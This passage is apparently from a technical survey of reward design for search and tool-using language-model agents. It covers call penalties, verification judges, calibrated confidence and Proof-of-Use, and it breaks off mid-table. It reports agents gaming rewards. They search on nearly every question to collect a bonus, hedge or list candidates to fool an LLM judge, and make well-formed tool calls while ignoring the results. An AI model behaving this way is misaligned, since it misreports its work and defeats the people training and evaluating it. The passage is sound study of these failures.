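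Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, faced the same difficulty in measuring excess searches. They define over-searching as continuing to search after the agent has reached the correct outcome, but note that a model may be right for the wrong reasons, or switch between right and wrong answers as it reads more. They therefore judge over-searching from average accuracy across many questions instead of labelling individual searches.

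A designer might add a corroboration bonus, $b$, to encourage the second check. Suppose a correct answer earns $(1+b) \times 0.866$ with two calls and 1 with a single call. The two rewards are equal when $b$ is about 0.155. In the all-correct group, the checking rollout still gets −2.0 with a bonus of 0.15, but gets +2.0 with a bonus of 0.16. A tiny change in the bonus would therefore determine whether training discourages or encourages the second call, and in either case a sham check would earn the same as a genuine one.

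### Fewer calls at similar accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared their agents with Search-R1, which has no penalty for searching. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO doesn't compare rollouts in groups, so there is no group minimum to use, and the PPO version applies the cosine formula directly to the number of calls. A correct answer then earns 0.866 with one call and 0.707 with two, even if the question can't be answered with one.

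These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models on Natural Questions, which mostly need one fact, and HotpotQA, which links facts from several Wikipedia articles:

| Agent | Natural Questions accuracy | Calls | HotpotQA accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, PPO | 44.9% | 3.28 | 38.0% | 3.74 |
| OTC-PO, PPO | 44.6% | 1.04 | 38.3% | 1.46 |
| Search-R1, GRPO | 39.9% | 1.70 | 34.1% | 2.11 |
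| OTC-PO, GRPO | 44.4% | 0.99 | 36.6% | 1.01 |

The largest reduction was 68.3%, for PPO on Natural Questions. On the same comparison, tool productivity rose by 215.4%. Tool productivity is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{tool calls}}$$

The two headline figures are nearly equivalent, because cutting calls by 68.3% with accuracy unchanged multiplies productivity by about 3.15, a rise of 215%.

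Tool productivity is a poor guide to whether a check was worthwhile. In the earlier example of independent sources that are each right 80% of the time, an agent that consults one source has a productivity of 0.80. If it consults two, and a third when they disagree, its accuracy rises to 89.6%, but it makes 2.32 calls on average and its productivity falls to 0.39.

Still, most of Search-R1's extra searches seem to have been useless. The 7-billion-parameter PPO version of OTC-PO was more accurate than Search-R1 on each of five benchmarks that neither agent had trained on, and it made between one and two calls per question instead of three to four. This is good evidence that an agent that makes too many calls can drop many of them without losing accuracy.

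The penalty lowered the accuracy of the smaller PPO model, which has 3 billion parameters, from 40.3% to 35.5% on Natural Questions and from 27.9% to 26.0% on HotpotQA, although the GRPO version of the same size improved on both. Wang and colleagues also changed the instructions, telling their agents to search only when they lack knowledge and to make every search count. The reward may therefore not explain the whole reduction in calls.

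Similar averages can also hide changes in individual answers. On Natural Questions, the larger PPO agent was right on 6.5% of questions that Search-R1 got wrong, and wrong on 6.9% that Search-R1 got right. Two separately trained models will normally differ on some questions. Harm from skipping a second search would show up in the second group, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many of those errors came from stopping too early.

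### A claim-checking agent that improved with the penalty

A penalty can even raise accuracy. In *ToolSciVer*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide whether the figures, tables and text of a scientific paper support or refute a claim. The agent can extract a row or column from a table, convert a chart into text or enlarge part of a figure. The reward uses OTC-PO's formula with $c = 5$ and adds terms for formatting, response length and failed tool calls.

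They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without the OTC term, leaving the rest of the reward unchanged:

| Training | SciVer accuracy | MuSciClaims accuracy | Calls per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the OTC term | 76.96% | 73.47% | 1.05 | 2,760 |
| With the OTC term | 81.20% | 78.61% | 0.74 | 1,362 |

Accuracy rose by 4.24 and 5.14 points. The agent also made 30% fewer tool calls, even though the evaluation prompt encouraged tool use.

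With only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, so three rollouts that guess without tools have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A lucky guess would set the minimum to zero tool calls, and a correct rollout with one call would then lose about 10% of its reward. Surprisingly, the agent improved anyway, so underestimating the minimum need not be disastrous.

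Zhou and colleagues don't establish why the penalty helped. Responses became half as long, so the agent may have done better because it finished its reasoning within the 4,096-token training limit more often. Fewer calls also mean fewer chances for a tool to misread a table or chart.

Zhou and colleagues supply all the evidence with the claim and allow no web searches or outside documents, so the agent has no second source to consult. Another call can reread a chart or enlarge another panel, which may catch a reading error, but it cannot reveal that the paper itself is wrong. The experiment therefore supports penalizing unnecessary inspection of given evidence, but provides little evidence about the effect of dropping an independent source.

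### Penalizing calls mainly on easy questions

OTC-PO applies the same penalty to an extra call whether nearly all the rollouts succeeded or only one did. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the penalty according to difficulty, using Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO). EAPO trains with groups of 16 rollouts and ensures that at least two use no tools by forbidding tools in the instructions and disabling them. These tool-free rollouts show whether the model could have answered unaided.

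The difficulty $d$ is the share of rollouts in the group that were wrong. With $k$ calls more than the fewest that worked, a rollout keeps this fraction of its original reward:

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-k}$$

| Rollouts that were right | Fraction kept with one extra call | With two extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.14 |

This penalty is heaviest where a check is least likely to correct an error. If a misleading source fools most of the rollouts, the question counts as difficult and the penalty for extra calls is small. If only the rollouts that checked are right, they set the minimum number of calls and lose no reward.

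On easy questions, EAPO penalises extra calls far more heavily than OTC-PO does. Suppose four of five rollouts are right, three with one call and one with two. Assuming ordinary group normalisation, the rollout with two calls would get an advantage of about +0.24 under OTC-PO and −0.51 under EAPO. So EAPO can discourage a correct rollout for making a check even when some rollouts in the group are still wrong.

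If a tool-free rollout answers correctly from memory, the minimum number of calls is zero, so consulting even a single source counts as one call too many. The agent learns to rely on its memory for such questions, which is efficient as long as the fact hasn't changed since training.

Across nine benchmarks in mathematics and question answering, EAPO nevertheless scored 7% to 10% higher than GRPO in relative terms and made 18% to 25% fewer calls, depending on the model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, average F1 on the four question-answering benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 51.6 while calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics, the number of calls hardly changed.

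EAPO includes other changes, such as giving more weight to words the model was unsure of in correct answers, so Chen and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect by removing it. Without the penalty, HotpotQA F1 fell from 54.1 to 51.2 and calls rose from 1.99 to 3.49. The penalty therefore cut calls by 43% and made the agent slightly more accurate, though a much stronger penalty reduced accuracy. Plain GRPO reached 54.4 on HotpotQA with 2.62 calls, so EAPO's only advantage over it on that benchmark was making fewer calls.

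*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach to questions about images. It penalizes searching only when a question is marked as answerable without search, because a uniform penalty can suppress searches the agent needs. Under both methods, the agent must judge for itself at test time which questions are easy, using the question and its first results. A page with a false but confidently worded answer may make a hard question look easy.

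### A budget that grows with the task

Another option is to leave some calls free. *Synthesize and Reward* trains agents on 20 simulated services, such as banking, calendars and travel booking, where each task has a known list of required calls. If a task requires $n_{\text{req}}$ calls, the agent's budget $B$ and its penalty for making $N$ calls are:

$$B = n_{\text{req}} + \lceil \beta\, n_{\text{req}} \rceil, \qquad R_{\text{eff}} = -0.5\,\frac{\max(0,\,N - B)}{B}$$

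With $\beta = 0.5$, a task that requires one call has a budget of two, and one that requires four has a budget of six, so even a one-call task leaves room for a check. With $\beta = 0$, the budget equals the number of required calls, so any confirming call exceeds it.

The developers retrained a 4-billion-parameter model without the penalty and with a zero-slack budget. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and T-Eval measures separate skills such as planning.

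| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget with no slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On BFCL Multi-Turn and τ²-bench, the strict budget produced lower scores than no penalty, and the looser budget produced the highest. This fits the idea that agents need some calls to explore or confirm. But the 6.6-point drop on BFCL Multi-Turn may be partly noise, because regenerating the training data with a different teacher model lowered the same model's score by 6.4 points. The τ²-bench result is stronger evidence, because changing the teacher moved that score by only 0.4 points.

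Calls that incur no efficiency penalty can still lower the reward, because another term, with a weight of 0.2, measures the share of calls that use a tool on the required list. If the agent makes four required calls and confirms the result with a different tool, that share drops to 80% and the reward falls by 0.04. Under the strict budget, the efficiency penalty for the same call would have been only 0.019. The agent keeps its full reward only if it checks with a tool the task already required, which for many facts will be a less independent check.

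A budget also doesn't account for how the agent uses its spare calls. *CRISP* (2026) instead trains a model to recognise which steps contributed to the evidence for an answer, and penalises the other steps when the answer is correct. A confirming search could escape this penalty if the model counts confirmation as a contribution, but not if it counts only the steps needed to reach the answer.

Research on human preferences suggests that the number of tool calls is a poor measure of waste. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose the more efficient of two successful attempts by ride-booking agents. They fitted a score that deducts for extra messages to the user and extra tool calls. On new tasks, the score predicted people's choices 90.6% of the time when the attempts differed in messages, but no better than chance when they differed only in tool calls. People also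 agreed with each other least on those pairs. Han and colleagues note that an agent may make an extra call to check something the customer asked for.

### What reliable sources hide

An efficiency penalty does little harm on a benchmark if the checks it removes would rarely have corrected an error. Suppose a second check corrects half of the errors caused by a misleading first source. If the first source is misleading on 1% of questions, dropping the check lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. That loss would be easy to miss on a test with 3,000 questions and accuracy of about 45%, where the standard error of one agent's score is about 0.9 points. If the first source is misleading on 20% of questions, dropping the check lowers accuracy by ten points.

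The benchmarks behind these results are much closer to the first situation. In the OTC-PO and EAPO experiments, agents searched Wikipedia for answers to questions mostly written from Wikipedia. ToolSciVer's claims can be false, but its agent judges them against evidence that the benchmark treats as correct. The simulated services return their actual records. None of these evaluations deliberately included misleading or conflicting sources, so they can show that agents waste calls but not the harm done by dropping a second source when the first is wrong.

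Xie and colleagues varied the quality of the sources, but they tested existing models and did not train them for efficiency. When they replaced current Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, but the cost of each correct response rose 3.6 times as the models searched more. The extra searches seem to have partly made up for the worse sources. An agent trained on Wikipedia to stop after one call might not make them.

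They also found that models with access to search answered more of the answerable questions correctly (68.8% instead of 55.5%) but recognised fewer of the unanswerable ones (47.7% instead of 54.7%). One model's accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while it kept getting worse at recognising unanswerable ones. When searches on an unanswerable question returned only documents suggesting that it had no answer, the models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more. They declined less than 20% of the time when the searches returned only documents that seemed to support an answer. So another search helps if it finds contrary evidence, but can do harm if it only adds evidence for the same conclusion.

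Newer benchmarks could test penalised agents under these conditions. Each of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* (2026) includes a plausible document that directly states a false answer and two indirect lines of evidence that lead to the true one. Agents that could solve the tasks without the false document often adopted its answer when it was present. An agent trained to stop at the first adequate result would be especially vulnerable, because the false document also takes the least work to use. *DeepStress* (2026) lowers the quality of retrieved documents in controlled steps and records whether agents notice.

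The most direct comparison would run OTC-PO's agents and Search-R1 in two kinds of test world from *EchoSpec*. One kind adds paraphrased copies of a false claim to the 2018 Wikipedia collection that Search-R1 uses, and the matching kind adds copies of the true claim instead. The results would show how much accuracy OTC-PO's agents lose by making fewer calls when sources are misleading. The loss could be small if Search-R1's extra searches mostly return more copies of the false claim.

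## VeriCUA and related systems: learning when a check is needed

Penalising every tool call discourages useful checks along with useless ones. Some developers instead train a model to recognise when a check is likely to change the result. VeriCUA does this for a program that decides whether another agent has finished its task, while LocalAgent and SVRL do it for questions about images.

### How VeriCUA inspects a finished task

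A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by clicking and typing. To train one by reinforcement learning, a developer needs to know whether each attempt succeeded, and screenshots often don't show this. They may show a document with the right title but not whether the agent saved it. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge these attempts and to inspect the computer when the screenshots are not enough.

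The trained model, called the Judge, reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The attempt succeeds if every condition is satisfied and fails if any is violated. Otherwise, the Judge sends the unresolved conditions to the Probe, a separate model that operates the computer for up to 15 steps and returns evidence. The Judge can use the Probe at most twice, and the Probe is not updated during training.

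One example task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation. An untrained Judge, GPT-5.4, asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. VeriCUA's Judge asked the Probe to look for a slide without notes, and stopped when the Probe found one.

VeriCUA checks the state of a task rather than comparing sources. The Probe can open the saved file directly, while a search agent usually has only other people's accounts of a fact. The Judge is also instructed to accept the Probe's findings unless a screenshot clearly contradicts them, so it is unlikely to request a check and then ignore the result.

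### A reward for knowing when to stop

GRPO compares several rollouts from the same starting point, which is easy for a search agent because it can start again from the question. The Judge starts from a computer in the state that another agent left it. Repeating that agent's actions may not recreate the state, because details such as unsaved edits can differ even when the screenshots match. Using the Probe changes the state as well. Each end state therefore allows only one attempt at verification, and there is no second attempt to show whether the Probe was needed. Wang and colleagues build that information into the reward instead:

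| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the Judge's verdict is right with probability $p$ before probing and $p'$ afterward, the expected rewards are

$$\text{stop: } 1.7p - 0.7 \qquad \text{probe: } p' - 0.3$$

Even a Probe that always revealed the truth would be worth using only when $p$ is below about 82%. A Judge that is right 85% of the time without probing gets an average reward of 0.745, but only 0.70 if it uses a perfect Probe. The schedule therefore allows some wrong verdicts in order to reduce probing.

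A probe that leaves the verdict unchanged increases the expected reward only when $p$ is below 57%, because it reduces the penalty for being wrong. A Judge that picks the likelier of two verdicts should be right at least half the time, so this leaves only the narrow range from 50% to 57%. When the Judge does probe, a genuine check always has a higher expected reward than a sham one, because the deduction is the same however many steps the Probe takes. In the Hermes environment, by contrast, a thorough check could lead to a larger deduction than a sham one.

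Because an unresolved verdict earns the lowest reward, even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores higher than admitting that the evidence is missing. This is reasonable for a program that must mark every attempt as a success or failure, but a search agent should be able to report that its sources disagree.

The training algorithm has no group of attempts to compare, so it measures each reward against the average for a batch of different end states. In a batch where 60% of verdicts are correct without the Probe, 20% are correct with it, 15% are wrong without it and 5% are wrong with it, a correct verdict with the Probe gets an advantage of +0.13. In a GRPO group of five correct verdicts, the only one that used the Probe would get −2.0. Comparing across end states therefore keeps a small penalty for checking small. However, a verdict on a difficult end state may score below average even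 if the Judge chose its checks well.

### What training changed

Wang and colleagues trained the Judge on tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and also tested it on mobile and web tasks. The table shows how often verdicts agreed with programs that check the true outcome:

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt | 81.40% | 66.25% | 58.50% | 68.72% |
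| Untrained 4-billion-parameter model | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| The same model after training | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |

The trained Judge also used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4, depending on the benchmark. Most of its lead in agreement came from MobileWorld, which had only 100 test attempts, and its lead on OSWorld was 0.6 points.

On OSWorld, imitating examples from a larger model raised agreement from 73.73% to 79.41%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 82.00%. Without access to the Probe, the trained Judge reached only 74.09%, so the extra evidence mattered. But Wang and colleagues did not compare their reward schedule with one based only on correctness. The results show that the Judge learned to check better, but they don't show that penalizing Probe use taught it when to stop checking.

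The trained Judge's verdicts then served as the reward for training a computer-use agent, which produced encouraging but small gains. The share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.93% to 47.14%, or nine more of the 280 tasks. With verdicts from an untrained Judge, it rose to 45.71%, four tasks fewer than with the trained Judge. On 74 tasks that involved several applications and were not used in training the agent, the scores were 17.57% before training, 20.27% with the untrained Judge and 22.97% with the trained one.

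During this training, the trained Judge tried to use the Probe on only 4.28% of attempts. It disagreed with the true outcome on 18.6% of all attempts but rejected only 4.6% of successful ones, so most of its errors must have been accepting failed attempts. More probing might have caught some of these.

### LocalAgent: labelling the examples that need a tool

Another approach is to find out before training which examples need a check. In *LocalAgent*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter model to decide whether photographs show the same physical object. The model can send suspicious regions to tools that compare their appearance or geometry and return numerical scores.

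Guo and colleagues test the original model on each training example, once without tools and once with the tools' output. They label the example "no tool" if the model succeeds without tools, and "use tool" if it succeeds only with their output. They relabel some examples of both kinds as uncertain, so that the model doesn't learn too rigid a rule. The "use tool" label comes close to the definition of genuine verification, because the tool's result changed a wrong answer into a right one.

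A valid call earns a small reward on "use tool" examples and a small penalty on "no tool" examples. Skipping the tool has the opposite effect, and failed or repeated calls score lowest. When the final answer is wrong, the combined reward for tool use and formatting can add at most 0.06 or subtract at most 0.12.

This limit keeps tool use from outweighing correctness when a group contains both right and wrong answers. It is less effective when every rollout in a group is wrong, because GRPO's normalisation then magnifies even small rewards.

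| Training | Average accuracy | Questions with a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| LocalAgent | 80.70% | 12.13% |
| Without the labels | 79.39% | 30.68% |
| No positive tool or format reward on wrong answers | 80.23% | 14.21% |

The labels mainly reduced unnecessary calls. Removing both the reward and the penalty on wrong answers lowered accuracy to 79.5%, and raising the limits to 0.10 and 0.20 lowered it to 77.1%. A model trained without tools on the same data scored 75.8%.

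Tool use can't account for most of LocalAgent's improvement over the original model. On questions with two photographs, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.6%. LocalAgent used a tool on only 11.27% of the questions the original model had answered wrongly, or about 2.6% of all two-photograph questions. Even if every such call corrected an error, at least eight points of the improvement came from questions on which the agent used no tool. About two thirds of its calls were on questions the original model had answered correctly, so the calls were only moderately well targeted at questions that needed a check.

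The kind of evidence also affected accuracy, which averaged 75.64% when Guo and colleagues replaced the comparison tools with one that returned cropped parts of the photographs. A crop goes back through the same vision system that may have missed the detail. The comparison tools use separately trained models, so their errors may be more independent of that system's errors, the same property that makes a second source useful.

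However, training lowered accuracy on TWIN-Eval, a test set that resembles the training photographs, from 82.9% to 74.5%. The model trained without tools showed most of the same drop. In a sample of 1,000 questions, LocalAgent did better than the original model on the difficult comparisons that training had emphasised (80.9% against 72.1%), but much worse on the rest (69.2% against 88.8%).

### SVRL: searching selectively and filtering the results

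SVRL, the method from *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trains a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and penalises only unnecessary searches. Before training, the model tries each question once without searching. If it answers correctly, SVRL labels the question as not needing a search. If the model then searches on that question during training, its reward for a correct answer is cut to a tenth.

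A correct answer on a question with this label earns 1.0 without a search and 0.19 with one, if the rest of the rollout is perfect. A confirming search is therefore almost never worthwhile, even if the model's first success was a lucky guess. The labels can also go out of date as the model learns. *SAAS* (2026) finds that fixed penalties do not reliably indicate when a search is needed, because the agent changes during training. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) instead evaluates individual search decisions by comparing how reliable the agent's conclusion is with and without the evidence. In one of its examples, the agent runs a second search to confirm who a performer's father was, while an agent trained by another method names the father of the wrong man.

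SVRL also rewards the agent for judging its search results. After each search, the agent marks every retrieved summary as useful or not. During training, GPT-5 marks the same summaries using the correct answer, and the agent's reward depends on how closely its marks match GPT-5's. This factor counts only when the final answer is correct. It gives the agent an incentive to read the results, although the agent could still mark them correctly and then answer from memory.

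The full method was the most accurate on FVQA, a set of factual questions about images:

| Training | Accuracy | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with a uniform search penalty | 56.4% | 80.3% |
| Language model judges correctness | 58.1% | 36.7% |
| Reward for useful queries, no selective penalty | 57.7% | 97.6% |
| Selective penalty | 59.9% | 80.3% |
| Evidence filtering | 64.2% | 61.2% |

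The selective penalty improved accuracy without reducing searches. On a second benchmark, InfoSeek, searching rose from 59.7% to 85.8% of questions and accuracy from 55.1% to 57.0%. Adding evidence filtering raised accuracy further on both benchmarks and reduced searching. Learning to judge the evidence may therefore have helped more than the penalty did, but the versions differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate either effect.

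Agents gamed two of the rewards. The reward for useful queries applied only to correct answers, but the model still learned to search on almost every question to collect it, much as agents did under other gated bonuses. When a language model judged correctness instead of an exact-match test, the agent gave longer, hedged answers or listed several possibilities, and the judge sometimes accepted them. This agent also searched on fewer than half as many questions as the baseline. It may have listed candidates instead of finding out which was right, though the experiment didn't test that. The developers went back to exact match for training.

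The trained agent was still much better at keeping useful evidence than at rejecting noise. It agreed with GPT-5 on 71.3% of 5,490 summaries. It rejected only 82 of the 2,933 that GPT-5 labeled useful, but accepted 1,495 of the 2,557 that GPT-5 labeled noise. An agent that accepts more than half of the noise may treat an answer as confirmed when it hasn't been.

### Searching can make agents overconfident

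Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how tools affect confidence. They tested the same 3-billion-parameter model in three conditions: without tools, with instructions for using a tool, and after reinforcement learning with that tool. The model used web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics, and reported its confidence with each answer. They then compared average confidence on the questions that it had answered wrongly in all three conditions:

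| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and training increased the effect. Running code made it less confident in them. A 72-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern without training, but search raised its confidence by only 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points on the two factual benchmarks.

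Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. They argue that the agent treats having searched as "due diligence", and they show a case where it remained almost certain even though its sources disagreed. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so part of the difference could come from the type of question. Testing both tools on the same questions would help separate the effect of the tool from that of the question type.

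### Why overconfident agents stop too early

A check is most useful when the current answer might be wrong. An agent that overestimates its accuracy therefore underestimates the value of checking. Under VeriCUA's reward, a Judge that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it stops and 0.70 if it uses a perfect Probe. If it estimates its accuracy at 90%, its estimated reward for stopping is 0.83, and it skips the check.

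Search agents face a similar decision even when there is no penalty for searching. Xuan and colleagues, using instructions adapted from Search-R1, tell the agent to search if it lacks knowledge and to answer when it needs no more. An agent that mistakes a misleading page for good evidence will conclude that it can answer.

Some causal evidence supports parts of this account. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model declined to answer less often when its confidence was raised and more often when it was lowered. It had no tools, so the experiment did not test whether confidence also affects the decision to search again. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a search agent's confidence after its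 last retrieval strongly influences the confidence it reports with its answer, so the effect of a misleading final page could carry over into the reported confidence.

Agents do stop early. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses tasks where researchers can calculate which answers the evidence still allows. Once one trained agent had named a single answer as its belief, it committed to that answer on 95% of turns even when the evidence still allowed others. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol shop for the best product in a large online store. It succeeded in 90% of attempts when the store was neutral, but when the store promoted other products it failed all 50 times, each time buying something from the first of 88 pages of results. Instructions that included verifying the decision before buying raised its success rate to 80%.

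But confidence alone does not determine when an agent stops. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds that agents rarely act on their own judgments of the evidence. Telling them a stopping rule had a partial effect on only two models, while enforcing the rule in software worked much better. Better confidence estimates may therefore do little unless training or software also connects them to the decision to stop.

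### Rewarding accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents with a reward for accurate confidence. If $q$ is the confidence that the agent reports, from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -0.5\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The new reward gives a correct answer at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0. An earlier formula gave both correct and wrong answers zero when the agent reported no confidence, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 22.3%. With the new reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 45.5%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 52.8 to 30.3 percentage points.

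Unlike an outcome reward, a reward like this could also give credit for a second source that improves only the agent's confidence. Under this formula, the agent does best by reporting its true chance $p$ of being right, and then expects to earn $p + p^2/2$. In the earlier example of sources that are each right 80% of the time, the expected rewards are:

| Evidence | Accuracy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
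| One source | 80% | 1.120 |
| Two independent sources | 80% | 1.141 |
| A source and a copy, recognised as a copy | 80% | 1.120 |
| A source and a copy, treated as independent | 80% | 1.110 |

An independent second source increases the reward because the agent can raise its confidence when the two sources agree and lower it when they disagree. A copy of the first source adds no reward, and treating it as independent support lowers the reward. A sham check also adds no reward because the agent ignores the result. Unlike a bonus for two web addresses, this reward depends on what the agent learns from the second source.

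However, the increase is only 0.021, so even a small penalty per call could cancel it. The increase also depends on the reward formula. In DualStake, the confidence term adds the agent's confidence to the reward when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong, within limits of 0.1 and 0.9. For the sources in the table, that term averages 0.54 whether the agent consults one or two, so DualStake's reward gives no credit for the second source in this example. DualStake did reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy from 51.8 to 17.8 percentage points for one model. Neither team tested whether its reward made agents consult more independent sources.

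## Proof-of-Use: testing whether the agent depends on what it retrieved

A reward for accurate confidence credits the agent for what it learned from a source only through the confidence it reports at the end. Proof-of-Use tests the agent earlier and more directly. During training, the software alters a tool's result and measures whether the agent's judgment of that result changes. *PoU* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to counter tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns reward through well-formed tool calls without really using the results.

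### The evidence for tool-call hacking

Ma and colleagues look for two kinds of tool-call hacking. An agent may send nearly all its requests to one tool, whatever the question needs, or its reasoning may not depend on what the tools return. An outcome reward permits both, because an agent that ignores a page and answers correctly from memory gets the same reward as one that used the page to answer. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes the same shortcut on medical questions, where models trained only on outcomes retrieve evidence and then guess from memory.

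To see how an agent divides its calls, Ma and colleagues retrained DeepResearcher with a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts taken from Wikidata and Wikipedia, alongside its web search and browser. They called the new version DeepResearcher+ and counted each agent's calls on 1,000 test questions:

| Agent | Web search | Knowledge graph | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 88.4% | not available | 11.6% |
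| DeepResearcher+ | 94.6% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Proof-of-Use | 51.8% | 27.5% | 20.7% |

With a third tool available, DeepResearcher+ relied on web search even more and almost stopped opening pages. That is bad for cross-checking, since a short search extract may leave out the sentence that contradicts the answer. But uneven use is not in itself hacking, because web search may have been the most useful tool, and an agent can read its results carefully without consulting the graph. Accuracy also stayed close to the original agent's published scores. A language model judged 61.7% of DeepResearcher+'s answers correct on HotpotQA, compared with 64.3% for the original agent, and 67.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 66.6%.

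To test the agents' reasoning, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of tool results with the single word "content" and left the surrounding structure intact. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and would check the next point. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and decided to try another tool.

Ma and colleagues present this test as an example, showing one reasoning step from each agent. They write that the contrast held across questions and steps, but they give no rate. The example also stops before the final answer, so it doesn't show how often DeepResearcher answered from memory or how often a later search corrected it.

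Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) do report a rate for a related test on a different agent in *Search-G1*. They took questions from the Natural Questions dataset that agents had answered correctly after searching, replaced the correct answer in the retrieved documents with another name or value, and had each agent answer again. Their adaptation of Search-R1 kept its original answer in 4.9% of cases with 3 billion parameters and 4.6% with 7 billion. This suggests that search agents rarely keep an answer when the documents give a different one.

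However, Cheng and colleagues warn that a changed answer doesn't prove that the agent weighed the evidence. The agent may copy whatever the document contains, or the alteration may confuse it. They also asked people to read 180 correct answers from the smaller Search-R1 agent, and in 17.2% of cases the retrieved evidence did not support the answer. The replacement test probably misses many of these cases, because it needs a document that contains the answer.

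### How Proof-of-Use works

Proof-of-Use gives each retrieved item, such as a web page or a paragraph, an ID. After each tool call, the agent must begin its next piece of reasoning by stating, yes or no, whether the result was helpful. It must then list the IDs of the items it is relying on, or write that there are none.

A citation reward checks the form of this statement. A step earns +1 if the software can read it, any IDs it cites exist, and a "yes" cites at least one ID while a "no" cites none. Any other step earns −1, and the rollout receives the average over its steps. An agent could earn the full reward without reading anything, by always answering "yes" and citing the first ID or by always answering "no" and citing nothing.

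The perturbation reward is meant to prevent this. For each rollout, the software picks one step with valid citations and measures $q$, the probability that the model gives to the verdict "yes". It then alters the evidence and measures the probability again, as $q'$. If the verdict was "yes", it replaces the text of the cited items with snippets on an unrelated topic. If the verdict was "no", it replaces one returned document with a lure, a passage that a language model has written to look relevant but that need not be true. The reward is

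$$R_{\text{pert}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the verdict was yes} \\ q' - q & \text{if the verdict was no} \end{cases}$$

Finally, an answer-support reward connects the evidence to the answer. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the question, the answer and everything the agent cited, and gives 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether the answer can reasonably be derived from that evidence. The first version of the method averages this score with the F1 score of the answer and gives the three parts equal weight:

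$$R = \frac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{pert}} + \frac{R_{\text{support}} + \text{F1}}{2}\right)$$

A badly formed rollout earns −1. A revised version mixes the rewards adaptively instead of using fixed weights.

### A perturbation worked through

Suppose the question is when a bridge opened. The agent opens a page that gives 1932 and assigns the verdict "yes" a probability of 0.90. The software then replaces the page with a passage about baking bread, and the probability of "yes" drops to 0.20. The perturbation reward is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. An agent that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.90 regardless of what it read gets a reward of 0.

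If the first verdict had been "no", with the probability of "yes" at 0.10, the software would have inserted a lure about the bridge. If that probability then rose to 0.75, the reward would be 0.65.

The table combines the example with the other rewards, using the equal weights of the first version:

| Rollout | Citation | Perturbation | Support | F1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported, verdict responds | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
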